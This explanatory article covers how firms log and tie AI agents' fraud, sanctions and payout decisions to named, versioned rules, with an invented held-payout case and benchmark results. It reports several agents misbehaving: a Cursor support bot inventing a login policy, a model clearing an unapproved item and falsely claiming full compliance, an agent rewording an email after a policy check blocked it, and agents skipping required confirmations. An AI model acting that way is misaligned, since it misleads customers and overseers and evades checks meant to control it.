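# Recording Fraud and Policy Decisions Made by AI Agents for Review and Dispute

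## How AI agents enforce rules, and who later needs the record

Banks, payment companies and online marketplaces decide every day whether to send a payment, keep an account open or give a customer money back. They follow their own fraud rules, company policies and legal duties, such as the duty to freeze the assets of people on sanctions lists. A rule here is a written condition with a consequence, and it has a name and version number so that people can later tell which text applied. When a firm's software holds a payment, closes an account or refuses a refund because of a rule, it takes an enforcement action. Enforcement actions also include steps in a customer's favour, such as clearing someone whom a screening program had flagged.

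In 2025 and 2026, some firms handed part of this work to AI agents. An agent can complete an enforcement action in seconds, and perhaps nobody looks at it until the customer complains or an inspector asks. The decision record then determines how much anyone can find out. It stores the inputs to that one decision, the rule applied, the outcome, and who or what took part.

### What an agent is

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets it call tools, which are functions such as looking up an account, querying a login history or placing a hold on a payout. The software runs each function the model calls and returns the result, then the model picks the next step, and this repeats until the task is done. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that combine a language model with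 tools, memory and reasoning to carry out multi-step tasks autonomously. For fraud work, *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) uses the narrower term "investigation agent" for an agent that gathers evidence on a single case and returns a verdict with a written rationale.

Firms have long used two simpler kinds of software for the same job. A fixed rule program compares data with conditions that a person wrote. The same data always give the same outcome, and a programmer can identify the line of code responsible. A scoring model returns a number, and a person chooses the threshold that determines what action follows. Chartis Research's *The third era of alert adjudication* describes models that give each alert a risk score, based for example on a name match or on the size and frequency of transactions, and suppress every alert below the threshold.

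An AI agent chooses which steps to take in each case and writes its own reason for the decision. It may check the login history in one case and skip it in the next. A reviewer can explain a fixed program's decision from its code and input, even a year later, but the steps an agent took are lost unless some system stored them at the time. The agent's stated reason is also text generated by the model, and it may not name the factors that produced the decision.

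### Agents that decide and agents that recommend

Valley National Bank, a US regional bank with over $60 billion in assets, uses an AI agent to review sanctions alerts. Sanctions screening compares the parties to a payment with lists of people and organisations that the bank may not deal with. According to WorkFusion's *Valley Bank automates sanctions alert adjudication for faster payments, better employee experience* (2026), a case study by the software's vendor, the bank handles over 100,000 wire transfers a month. These typically lead to 20,000 alerts, of which more than 99% are false. The agent clears false alerts itself, which lets the payments pass, and escalates the alerts it cannot clear to the bank's analysts.

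In the case study, Onni Chan, the bank's sanctions compliance manager, credits the agent with "a meaningful reduction in our OFAC volumes" (OFAC is the US Treasury office that administers sanctions). The trade news site The Paypers cites the bank's sanctions compliance manager as saying that the bank automated 61% of its sanction-hit reviews and processes an average of 14,000 alerts a month. Neither account gives the number of alerts the agent wrongly cleared, which is the figure an outsider would most want. WorkFusion refers only to "pre-built AI models" and does not specify a language model, so its product is an agent in the trade's sense but possibly not in the stricter sense above.

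Starling Bank in Britain uses an AI agent to handle anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts, which a monitoring system raises when a customer's transactions look suspicious. Normally an analyst collects the identity documents, account history, device data and earlier alerts, writes down the reasoning, and closes the alert, escalates it or files a suspicious activity report with the National Crime Agency. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* reports that the agent investigates, produces the audit trail and issues a decision, all within 17 seconds. The same system therefore makes the decision and writes the record of it. Starling has not disclosed whether the agent runs on a third-party language model or an in-house system, how much people review its decisions, or how many alerts it handles.

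"AI augments our work, but all judgments remain with our team," said Hans-Georg Beyer, chief credit risk officer at the German bank Commerzbank, in a report by the consultancy McKinsey, summarised in The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. McKinsey advises banks to have agents collect data and prepare documented recommendations, while people assess the findings and answer for the outcome. It estimates that this could save 30 to 50% of the human effort in transaction-monitoring investigations.

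*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a smaller deployment in which the AI makes recommendations and human analysts decide. The system looks for money mules, people who pass stolen money through their own accounts. When it flags an account, a language model writes a short narrative on why the account looks risky, and the case goes to a team of three full-time analysts. In its first month of live use, the system raised 302 alerts, compared with 211 a month from the older rule-based system. The paper attributes the increase to broader coverage rather than noise. The analysts said in feedback sessions that the narratives made triage easier. However, they see the model's account of a case before they have formed their own view, and a record that names only the analyst as decision-maker would leave this out.

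So far, AI agents seem to recommend decisions more often than they make them. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026), a review of published systems, describes several investigation tools that produce a narrative, summary or case file for later review. Pan and colleagues surveyed practitioners across industries with 86 agent systems in production or pilot use and found that 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Their data end in November 2025 and lean towards the researchers' own professional networks, so the percentage is a rough guide at best.

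### The two errors

An enforcement system makes a false positive when it stops a legitimate customer, and a false negative when it lets a fraudster or a sanctioned person through. A bank could eliminate false negatives by holding every payment, or false positives by holding none, so any claim that a system is accurate needs to include both error rates.

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, measured both. The study built 12,200 synthetic customers from the UK and EU sanctions lists. Of these, 1,200 were listed persons, many with respelled names or slightly altered birth dates, and 11,000 were innocent people, some of whom shared a listed person's name or birth date. A name search raised the alerts. Three language models and several fixed rules then cleared or escalated each one under the same written policy. (The models had no tools and returned only a verdict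 and a reason, so the test covers the judging part of an agent's work.)

The rule that applied the policy's date-of-birth clause sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to a human investigator. The models sent between 0.6 and 16.9, because they could judge whether two similar surnames were the same name, which a spelling comparison cannot do. But the models also let through 1.5 to 2.2% of the listed persons for whom the search had raised an alert. The rule missed nobody once Huyut excluded 21 test customers whose birth dates the study had generated wrongly; with them included, it had seemed to do no better than the models. After the exclusion, none of the models could be shown to stay within two percentage points of the rule, the margin the study had fixed in advance. A cruder rule, which escalated only exact matches of the birth date, sent just as many innocent customers to an investigator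 and missed 49.1% of the listed persons. Real customers will produce different rates, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that either models or rules are simply safer.

The errors also come to light in different ways. Someone whose money is wrongly held will usually complain, but the person who gains from a wrongly cleared payment won't, and someone else bears the loss. In authorised push payment fraud, for example, criminals trick people into sending money themselves. Starling Bank, citing the trade body UK Finance, puts British losses to this fraud at £576.4 million for 2025, up 19% on the year before. Huyut adds that an agent that sends fewer alerts to people also removes people from exactly the decisions where a listed person could slip through.

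### A payout held by mistake

An agent can follow its rule and still stop the wrong person, as in this invented case. On 3 March 2026, a seller on an online marketplace is due a payout of €1,840. The marketplace's agent checks the payout against rule F-12, version 7, which requires it to hold payouts above €1,000 if the account was used from three or more new devices in 24 hours. Rules like this are meant to catch thieves who take over an account and empty it from devices the owner never used. The payout is above the limit and the system has counted three new devices, so the agent holds it.

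One of the three "new" devices was the seller's old laptop, which the system registered as new because she had updated its browser. The correct count was two, and F-12 would have allowed the money to be released with two new devices.

The agent applied the rule as written, but the count of new devices was wrong. The marketplace has no reason to doubt that count, and an employee who checks whether €1,840 and three new devices lead to a hold under version 7 will find that they do. The seller could quickly correct the error, since she knows the laptop is hers, but she does not know that the decision depended on a count of devices.

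### Who reads the record

The first person to need the record is the seller, who asks why her money is stuck and what she could show to get it released. A list of the three devices would help her, but the phrase "suspicious activity" would not. European law will support such requests for some decisions. Huyut notes that Article 76(5) of the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, requires meaningful human intervention in automated decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, or to change the level of checks on one. It also lets the customer obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. That wording would cover a bank's refusal to open an account, but probably not a marketplace's hold on one payout.

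If she complains, an internal reviewer at the marketplace checks whether F-12 was the right rule in the right version, and whether the facts fed into it were true. The second check is the one that matters here, and it requires the device data behind the number three.

The dispute may then go outside the company to an ombudsman, an arbitrator or a court, which has to decide whose account the evidence supports. This outside body cannot log in to the marketplace's systems and has no particular reason to trust them, so it will also ask whether the record is the same as it was on 3 March or whether someone edited it after the complaint.

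A regulator asks whether a control works across the whole customer base and will rarely care about one payout. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Starling £28,959,426 in 2024, well before the agent described above, for failings in its sanctions screening as a whole and for repeatedly breaching a ban on new accounts for high-risk customers. The FCA (2024) found that the bank's financial crime controls had failed to keep pace with the growth of its customer base, which had reached about 3.6 million. At the invented marketplace, a regulator would ask how many other payouts F-12 held because of a browser update.

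### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which people tend to use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing means reconstructing what the system did, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility. The paper's central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

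The claim follows almost directly from those definitions, but it is false in a looser sense of accountability. A law could make marketplaces compensate every seller whose payout they wrongly hold, without investigating the cause. The seller would get her money, but nobody would learn that the device count was broken. Nian and colleagues are right that evidence has to exist before anyone can find and fix the cause.

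In one example, an agent sends an email on behalf of a member of staff, and the next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. This raises three questions: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. In the invented payout case, the agent held €1,840 based on a count of three devices. The hold complied with F-12 as written, so an auditor who stopped at the second question would approve a wrong decision. The fault lay in the part of the system that recognises devices.

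Sometimes the record does not contain enough information to answer the second question. Nian and colleagues call such policy questions undecidable. Suppose the marketplace had raised the device threshold from two to three when it replaced version 6 of F-12 with version 7, and the record showed only two new devices and "F-12: hold", with no version number. The hold would comply with version 6 and violate version 7, and nobody could tell which version the agent had applied. More log entries would help only if one of them identified the version.

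## Tying each decision to a rule that can be named

When the seller in the invented payout case asks why her €1,840 is stuck, "rule F-12, version 7" is a true answer only if that rule produced the hold. Whether it did depends on how the marketplace built its system. A rule engine may make the decision and the agent carry it out, the system may decide by comparing a model's score with a threshold, or the agent may read the company's written policy and decide for itself. All three designs can leave a log entry containing "F-12", but in some of them the entry is much stronger evidence that the rule produced the hold.

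### A rule engine decides

A rule engine, or policy engine, is a program that applies rules written as code to the facts of a case and returns a decision. The agent looks up the account, collects the device history, checks with the engine whether the payout is allowed, and places a hold if the engine denies it. The engine's decision binds the agent only if the payment tool rejects any call that the engine has denied. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes such a set-up for agents on Amazon's cloud. Policies written in Cedar, an open-source policy language, allow or deny each tool call, and their conditions can refer to the call's parameters, such as the amount of a payment. The delay need not matter, since Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking an action before it runs and writing a protected record of it.

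After a decision, the firm can name the rule, its version and the facts used, and can replay the decision. But the decision can't take account of anything nobody wrote into the rules, and writing them takes work. For *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail system for agents, software drafted 45 formal rules covering 43 tools from the customer-service policies of a retailer, an airline and a telecoms company, and people corrected them by hand. Even so, the rules cover only the part of each policy that can be enforced by checking a tool call, and two of them are stricter than the policy text.

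Many of a bank's obligations may be hard to write as code. *BMMS* (2026), a method for measuring how well language models comply with written policies, admits an obligation only if a system could keep or break it in a single response or tool call. The share admitted was 68.0% for the specifications that AI vendors publish for their own models, 25.4% for conduct regulation and 16.0% for analytical guidance. These percentages are only a rough guide to how much can be written as code, because an obligation may pass this test and still be hard to code, or fail it and be easy.

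The code can also differ from the policy it is meant to implement. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public test sets in which a system applies written rules to cases. In a test set on US taxes, the official program omitted an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction came out negative, and restoring it changed 27 of 300 reference answers. Another program counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer's own exemption, but the total was right because the two mistakes cancelled out. Replay would not reveal either fault, because the same code gives the same result every time.

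An engine can also apply its rules only to the facts it receives. In *Governance at the Boundary*, Li and Wang (2026) had agents run money-laundering and identity checks. Each agent was split into several components, and each component passed a written summary to the next. When a relevant fact had to cross two handoffs, an open model with 32 billion parameters lost it in 9 of 16 cases in a fixed pipeline, and in 22 of 26 when a coordinating agent delegated the work. With gpt-4.1-mini, the losses were 1 in 30 and 1 in 18. Both models are old, and the problem may well shrink with better ones. But the agent sometimes escalated an innocent customer because the lost fact was the one that cleared them, such as a birth date that did not match the person on the watchlist.

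A rule engine is worth using for enforcement actions that harm someone or are hard to undo, as long as its rules depend on things the firm can count or look up.

### A score and a threshold

Suppose the invented marketplace had instead trained a model on past account takeovers. The model gives the payout a risk score of 0.91, and a rule holds any payout that scores above 0.85. The marketplace can record the rule's name and version, along with the score and the model's version.

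The same rule triggers every hold, so its name does not distinguish this seller's case from any other. She cannot dispute a score of 0.91, and a reviewer cannot tell from the score whether the browser update raised it. Finding out would require a separate analysis of the model, and that analysis may be wrong.

Scoring lets the marketplace use signals that no one would put in a rule. A login at an odd hour or a slightly unusual amount means little by itself, but a model can learn that the two together often precede a theft. The marketplace can also move the threshold and measure how many false positives it trades for false negatives. Scoring makes most sense for sorting large numbers of cases, with a person or a more specific rule deciding before anyone loses access to money for long.

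### The agent reads the policy

The remaining design gives the agent the policy document and relies on it to apply the text. *Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) argues for this design on the grounds that a language model can take context into account and can read rules as companies already write them, without translation into code. The paper proposes that before each consequential action the agent check four layers of rules (global, workflow, agent-specific and situational) and then proceed, correct itself or ask a person. The agent also records which rules it consulted. The paper concedes that the same question can produce different compliance verdicts on different runs.

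The firm can then name the clause the agent cited, but it cannot be sure that the clause led to the decision or that another run would have cited the same one.

Sometimes a policy's text does not settle which action is right. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found 17 places in the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, where a competent agent could justify more than one action. For example, the airline policy forbids changing a basic economy flight but lets any passenger upgrade the cabin, and it is unclear whether an agent may upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight. Some runs did this and others refused, and the clause supports both. When the test's maintainers later revised their tasks, they set opposite answers for two tasks that depend on this gap. The gaps in the retail policy did no harm because the retail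 tools reject a second change to an order, however the agent interprets the policy.

People also struggle to judge whether an agent has complied with policy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), human annotators agreed in only 65 to 74% of cases, and none of the automatic evaluators did better than always answering "compliant". The paper recommends turning each policy clause into a condition that a program can check against individual events, and marking the clauses that need interpretation.

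Letting the agent decide from a policy written in prose is easiest to defend for small, reversible favours, such as a goodwill credit, and for unusual cases where the agent only makes a recommendation to a person. It is harder to defend for a held payout, which fits neither description.

### The policy that Cursor did not have

In April 2025, users of the AI coding tool Cursor were logged out whenever they switched devices. When some wrote to customer support, a reply signed "Sam" told them that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy, according to Fortune. eWeek reports that the email described one device per subscription as "a core security feature".

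Sam was an AI agent and the policy did not exist. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, which makes Cursor, wrote "We have no such policy" in a Reddit post that Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* reproduces. Users could work on several machines, and the company was investigating whether a recent change to how it secured login sessions had caused the trouble. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* records that the episode reportedly led to cancelled subscriptions.

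The agent had not logged anyone out; it had only invented an explanation for the logouts. But a customer who receives such an email cannot tell whether the agent took action or only made up a reason, and the false rule drew attention away from a possible software fault. A simple check would have caught the false rule. Before sending a reply that cites a policy, the system looks up the rule's identifier and version in a register and blocks the reply if it finds no entry. This check proves only that the rule exists, so an agent can still cite a real rule that it misapplied or broke.

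### How often agents follow written policies

*HANDBOOK.md*, published by Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026), is the most demanding recent test of an agent working from a policy document. It contains 65 office tasks in ten fictional companies, each governed by a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. An agent might have to process the day's unread emails "according to the handbook". Names, limits and deadlines in the handbook change for every task, so a model cannot rely on a version it has seen before. Programs check the files, emails and tickets the agent leaves behind, and whether it did anything forbidden. A trial passes only if every check passes.

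On the July 2026 leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 ranked first, passing 36.2% of trials. The best model from another developer, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 23.5%. Strict scoring partly explains these low rates. If one failed check were allowed, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate would rise from 21.9% to about 46%. However, the failed check was often an approval or a stop condition, the part of a policy a bank would care about most.

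In one finance task, the handbook requires a manager's logged approval for certain unexplained items above $5,000. For an item of $7,500, the only approval came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed this and looked up who had posted it, but then mistook the analyst for the finance controller in its reasoning, cleared the item, and reported that every large item had a documented approval. Panavas and colleagues found that nearly every failed run ended with a confident claim of compliance, often citing the sections the agent had violated.

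Agents do much better when judged only on the outcome than when they must also follow the required process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. A typical task is to file a dispute over a bank transaction. US rules let the bank ask for written confirmation of a complaint made by phone, but the bank must then tell the customer that it is needed and give an address. An agent that files the dispute without telling the customer this reaches the right outcome but does not follow the process. Across 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right outcome and 13.8% both did so and followed the process; in banking, the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%.

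A language model did much of the grading, and its verdict was the only reason that 329 of the 466 runs with a good outcome but a bad process failed. An expert also reviewed a set of 120 runs and agreed with 95% of the model's failing verdicts on them. Yu and colleagues had used those 120 runs to tune the grader, so its accuracy on new runs is uncertain.

*BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that act on behalf of patients. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 81.6%, but broke a procedural rule in 36% of the cases it completed. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 14% of the cases it completed. A firm that picks its agent by completion rate could therefore choose one that skips permissions more often. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports at least one policy violation in 123 of 164 airline and retail runs with one small model and in 151 of 163 with another.

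These percentages do not carry over to a real payments team, and errors in the tests may have caused some of the failures. Xiao and Cai found a scorer that deleted decimal points, so it read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as nearly 26 million. Fixing it raised the acceptance rate of three models by more than 80 percentage points without any change to their answers. Xiao and Cai did not audit *HANDBOOK.md*, *CXBench* or *BABA-Bench*. Still, the results are poor across different graders and tasks, so a firm should not rely solely on an agent's reading of a policy to protect customers from wrong holds.

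### Identifiers, versions and dates

To name its rules, a firm first has to divide its policy into pieces small enough for a reviewer to test whether each one applied. "The payments policy" is too large for that test. The rule files Li and Wang used give every rule an identifier, a severity, a human-readable text and a machine-run check. The "rule cards" in *CXBench* add the law behind the rule and the evidence that should appear in the log if the agent complied. An enforcement rule also needs a version number and the dates between which that version was in force.

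The dates matter because a dispute often arrives after the rule has changed. If the invented marketplace replaces version 7 of F-12 with version 8 on 1 April and the seller complains on 10 April, the reviewer has to test the hold against version 7. That only works if nobody edits an old version in place. The marketplace also needs to decide which version applies when a seller requests a payout under one version and the agent rules on it under the next.

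Agents that read documents have to work out for themselves which version of the rules applies. In two of the *HANDBOOK.md* tasks, the agent's files include a superseded copy of the handbook. In others, an email from the handbook's author legitimately changes it, so an agent that follows the handbook as written gets the task wrong.

A rule can start to behave differently while its version number stays the same, because it relies on other software. F-12 refers to "new devices", and if engineers alter the separate software that determines what counts as new, F-12's results can change. Policy engines solve part of this by versioning rules together. In the logs of Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source engine, one identifier covers the policy and all its dependencies, according to Styra's description of the log fields. But if the count of three devices reaches the engine as an input, that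 identifier doesn't cover the software that counted them, and the marketplace has to record that software's version separately.

### When rules conflict

Two rules can apply to the same payout and require different actions. For example, a marketplace might have a rule that releases payouts to long-standing sellers at once, and the seller in question might be one of them. The marketplace needs a fixed method for resolving such conflicts, and its choice of method affects which rules it can later name as the basis for a decision.

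Under "refusal wins", which Cedar uses, any rule that forbids an action overrides every rule that permits it. According to the AWS security blog, the order in which Cedar evaluates the rules does not affect the result. A reader can therefore understand a prohibition without knowing the other rules. However, nobody can write an exception as a separate permission. If long-standing sellers are to be exempt from F-12, the exemption has to go into F-12.

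Under first match, the engine checks a list of rules in order and applies the first one whose conditions hold. This always gives exactly one rule name, which is convenient for a notice to the customer. But a rule's effect then depends on its position in the list, so a new rule inserted above F-12 can disable it without changing F-12's text or version. The record must therefore include the version of the whole list. The engine also doesn't check which later rules would have led to the same hold.

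A priority scheme ranks groups of rules. JITSudo's *Cedar Policies*, the documentation of a small access-control project, describes a scheme in which lower-priority rules cannot override a decision made by higher-priority ones. This suits a firm that wants legal duties to outrank company policy, and company policy to outrank sales promotions. Two rules in the same group can still conflict, so the scheme also needs a way to resolve conflicts within each group, usually by letting a refusal override an approval.

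### Which rule was decisive

Several rules often fire at once, meaning that their conditions are met, and some of them have nothing to do with the outcome. A test by removal separates them. Let F be the set of rules that fired and g the function that turns a set of fired rules into an outcome, including the method for settling conflicts. A rule r in F is decisive if

g(F) ≠ g(F without r).

A second rule in the invented payout case, F-20, flags an account for later review when a payout is more than twice the seller's average, but it does not stop the payout. On 3 March both F-12 and F-20 fire.

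| Rules kept | Payout | Account |
|---|---|---|
| F-12 and F-20 | held | flagged |
| F-20 only | released | flagged |
| F-12 only | held | not flagged |

F-12 is decisive for the hold and F-20 for the flag. The marketplace has to run the test separately for each enforcement action. If its record listed both rules as reasons for "the decision", the seller might spend a week explaining her sales figures, which had no bearing on the hold.

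The test fails when either of two rules would have been enough on its own. Suppose the seller had also changed her bank details the day before, and a third rule, F-31, holds every payout for 48 hours after such a change. If either F-12 or F-31 were removed, the other would still hold the payout, so neither is decisive. A program that records only decisive rules would then leave the field empty, even though the hold had two good grounds. Naming only one rule is no better. If the marketplace mentions only F-12, the seller could prove that the laptop is hers and F-31 would still hold her payout.

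The remedy is to list every minimal set of fired rules that suffices for the outcome. A set suffices if the outcome stays the same whichever of the other fired rules one keeps or drops, and it is minimal if removing any one rule makes it insufficient. Here there are two such sets, {F-12} and {F-31}, so the seller knows she has to defeat both. A set can also contain several rules. If the marketplace held any payout that drew two separate flags, two flagging rules would together form one set, and defeating either would make that set insufficient.

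This list contains everything the removal test would have found, because a rule is decisive exactly when it appears in every smallest set. If dropping a rule changes the outcome, no set without it can suffice. If dropping it doesn't change the outcome, the remaining rules suffice, so at least one smallest set leaves it out. The search may require trying every combination, which is 1,024 for ten fired rules and about a million for twenty, though few payouts will trigger as many as twenty.

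### What two policy engines return

Open Policy Agent can record which rules fired, but only if the firm has given those rules identifiers in advance. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, each entry holds an identifier for the decision, the path of the policy, the input, the result and the revision of the policy bundle, among other fields. The path might be "http/example/authz/allow", which identifies a policy but not necessarily a single rule within it. Another field lists the identifiers of all rules that evaluated successfully, but it omits any rule without an identifier. Even a complete list gives only F, the set of rules that fired. To find which of them were decisive, the firm has to run the case again with rules removed.

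According to its documentation, Cedar returns Allow or Deny, the "determining policies" and any errors. For a Deny, the determining policies are all the forbidding rules that the request satisfied, and for an Allow they are all the permitting ones. In the documentation's example, Jane asks to view Kevin's holiday photo. One rule permits her to do anything with that photo, and another forbids anyone but the owner to view photos tagged private. Cedar denies the request and lists the second rule as the determining policy. If the marketplace put its payout rules into Cedar, with a general permission for verified sellers, the response for 3 March would be Deny with F-12 and F-31 as determining policies. This matches the list of smallest sets, because each forbidding rule is enough by itself for a Deny.

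The match fails when no rule permits the action, because Cedar denies anything that no rule permits. If the seller were unverified, Cedar would still name F-12 and F-31, but removing both would not release her money. If no forbidding rule applied either, Cedar would refuse the payout and return an empty list of rules. The marketplace can avoid this by writing an explicit prohibition, such as "no payouts to unverified sellers", for every refusal it expects to have to explain.

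Cedar skips any rule that fails with an error and decides without it. The designers chose this so that one faulty rule among a hundred would not block every request. But if the device count is missing, F-12 cannot run, and a payout it would have blocked can go out. Cedar does return the failed rule's identifier, which the firm's own software can use to hold the payment.

### Rules and the judgement of the agent

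A firm might fairly object that it chose an agent because its rules were too crude, and that a rule engine would reintroduce the same problem. Huyut's sanctions test supports this objection, because the date-of-birth rule triggered investigations of innocent customers that the models avoided by judging the names.

Enforcing rules seems to reduce an agent's flexibility less than one would expect. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) compared ways of keeping an agent to a written procedure on 280 customer-service tasks. With an external program enforcing the rules, the agent's average success was 90%, close to its level without any control. Relying on instructions in the prompt reduced success to 64%, and using a second language model as a guard reduced it to 24%, because both blocked many actions that the procedure allowed. The external program would do less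 well with a real compliance manual, because the tasks in this test came with their constraints already spelled out.

*Concordat* (2026) instructed simulated customers to press the agent to skip a required confirmation. An ordinary agent broke the rule in 29 of 128 runs with one model and 13 of 50 with another. An agent with the rule enforced never broke it, and the difference in completed tasks was not statistically significant. The ordinary agent passed 13 runs that the other agent failed. In 11 of those, the other agent had refused several times and then handed the customer to a person, which takes staff time but is probably what the company would want.

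A firm can also let the agent use its judgement, but only on questions of fact. At the invented marketplace, the agent could compare the "new" laptop with the seller's registered one, conclude that they are the same machine, and record that finding with its evidence. Under F-12, the seller would then have two new devices, and the payout would be released. If the agent got it wrong, a reviewer could check that one finding instead of guessing how the agent had interpreted the whole policy. F-12 could also allow leniency through a clause that lets the agent release a payout when the seller confirms a device through a second channel. An exception made under that clause would have a rule and a version, just as a hold does.

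## What to record at the moment of decision

For someone to test a decision, the record has to include the rule's name and version, as well as information that exists only while the agent is working, such as the list of devices a tool returned, a first attempt that failed, or the prompt in use that day.

### A record of the held payout

The invented marketplace could store this record of its hold on 3 March:

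```
decision:     D-48213      payout: P-7719      seller: S-552
time:         2026-03-03 09:14:07 UTC
inputs:
  amount            EUR 1,840      (payout request)
  average payout    EUR 760        (account service 2.4)
  bank details set  2025-08-19     (account service 2.4)
  new devices       3              (device service 5.2)
     key K-301, fingerprint 9c1e, used 2026-03-02 21:40
     key K-302, fingerprint 44b7, used 2026-03-03 06:15
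     key K-118, fingerprint e05a, used 2026-03-03 08:52
rules:
  F-12 v7     fired: hold payout
  F-20 v2     fired: flag account
  F-31 v4     tested, not met
score:        none used
software:     payout-agent 3.1, model M-0226, prompt 18
tool calls:
  1 get_account(S-552)              ok, values above
  2 get_devices(S-552, hours=24)    ok, 3 devices above
  3 check_rules(inputs above)       hold, flag
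  4 hold_payout(P-7719)             timed out
  5 hold_payout(P-7719)             ok, 09:14:09
  6 flag_account(S-552)             ok
approval:     none required
acting for:   payments team > payout-agent
```

The key is a code that the marketplace's website stores on a device at first login. The fingerprint is a summary of the device's browser and operating system, and the device service treats any unfamiliar fingerprint as a new device.

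### What each field is for

The decision number connects the record to the seller's complaint, and the payout number connects it to the ledger. A number shared by several systems matters most when some of the evidence is missing. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which an agent may email attachments to outsiders only under a permission that a person approved beforehand. For one email, the agent's log contains neither a shared number nor a reference to a permission, and the server that issues permissions has lost its log for that hour, so nobody can tell whether a person approved the email. The times also matter because they show which version of F-12 applied and whether an approval came before or after the action.

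For each input, the record needs the value and its source, including the version of the software that produced it. If the marketplace later learns that version 5.2 of its device service miscounts after browser updates, it can search for every payout held because of a count from that version.

The record needs a line for F-31, the rule that holds payouts after a change of bank details, even though the rule did nothing. Without that line, a reviewer could not tell whether the system had tested F-31 or skipped it. Nian and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for whole phases of an agent's work, where a gap in the log can mean that a phase never happened or that nobody recorded it. The line also shows the seller that she only has to disprove the device count to get her money released.

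This hold involved no score. If it had, a reviewer would need both the score and the threshold in force at the time.

Replaying F-12 requires only the inputs and the rule version. The model and prompt versions help explain why the agent collected those inputs. If a new prompt makes the agent skip the account lookup, the firm can find all the decisions the agent made under that prompt.

The record of each tool call should include its arguments and results. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a log records that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data it returned, so the auditor cannot tell what happened. For the held payout, the argument "hours=24" shows that the agent asked about the right period. If it had asked for 48 hours, it could have counted devices that F-12 excludes. The software that carries the calls can write these entries, so the firm doesn't have to rely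 on the agent to report them. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose putting a layer of this kind around the agents.

Failed and blocked attempts belong in the record too. The first hold timed out, but the payment system may still have placed it. The seller's payout would then have two holds, and an employee who released only one would leave her money stuck. Nian and colleagues give a more troubling example, in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second attempt. A log with only the final email would not show that the agent had first tried to send something else.

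An approval is useful evidence only if the record shows who approved what, and when. In one of Zhao's constructed emails, the agent's chat interface had logged a user's confirmation, but the permission server's complete log contained no permission covering that recipient and attachment. The confirmation shows only a click from someone's account. If an employee at the marketplace approves a release of €184, the record should tie the approval to that amount so that it can't be used for €1,840.

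The action taken needs its own confirmation from the payment system, because a tool failure can prevent a payout from being held even after the agent has decided to hold it. The chain of delegation shows on whose behalf the agent acted. This is easy to lose when one agent hands work to another, which then calls an outside service, because the log of the final call may identify only the second agent. Nian and colleagues' own tool records who made the call but not the full chain above it.

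The record can also hold the agent's explanation of its decision, though whether that explanation is true needs a separate check.

### Three new devices or two

Suppose the marketplace had stored only "device count = 3", and the seller objects that one of the three devices that used her account was her old laptop. F-12 required the hold if all three devices were unfamiliar, but allowed the payout if two were unfamiliar and the third was her laptop. The record fits both cases, so the reviewer can't decide the objection. Zhao proves more generally that a method that never gives a wrong verdict must answer "undecidable" when the same records fit one history in which a claim is true and another in which it is false.

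With the full record, the reviewer looks up device K-118 in the account's device history and finds that the seller has used it since 2024. Only two devices were new, so the marketplace should release the money.

The laptop's fingerprint really was new on 3 March, so a record containing only fingerprints would repeat the device service's mistake. The marketplace also needs an identifier that survives a browser update. A thief could copy the key to another machine, so for a large payout the reviewer may also want hardware details that are harder to fake.

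### The five dimensions

Nian and colleagues work backwards from the verdict an auditor has to reach, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

Here s is the action, c its context, ν the finding on whether the action complied with the policy, r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the protection of the record against alteration. The system needs one property for each element, which the paper calls a dimension of auditability.

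| Dimension | What the auditor must establish | Where the payout record helps |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the system did | Tool calls with arguments and results |
| Lifecycle coverage | What led up to it, including retries, approvals and handoffs | The hold that timed out; no approval required |
| Policy checkability | Whether it complied with a stated rule | Rule versions and the list of devices |
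| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible | The line "acting for" |
| Evidence integrity | Whether anyone has altered the record | Nowhere; this takes protection such as hash chains or signatures |

A system can have four of these properties and lack the fifth. The other four depend on integrity, because an auditor cannot rely on anything in an untrustworthy record. Nian and colleagues argue that no sixth property is necessary, but concede that they have no formal proof. They treat privacy as a limit on what a firm may record, not as part of auditability.

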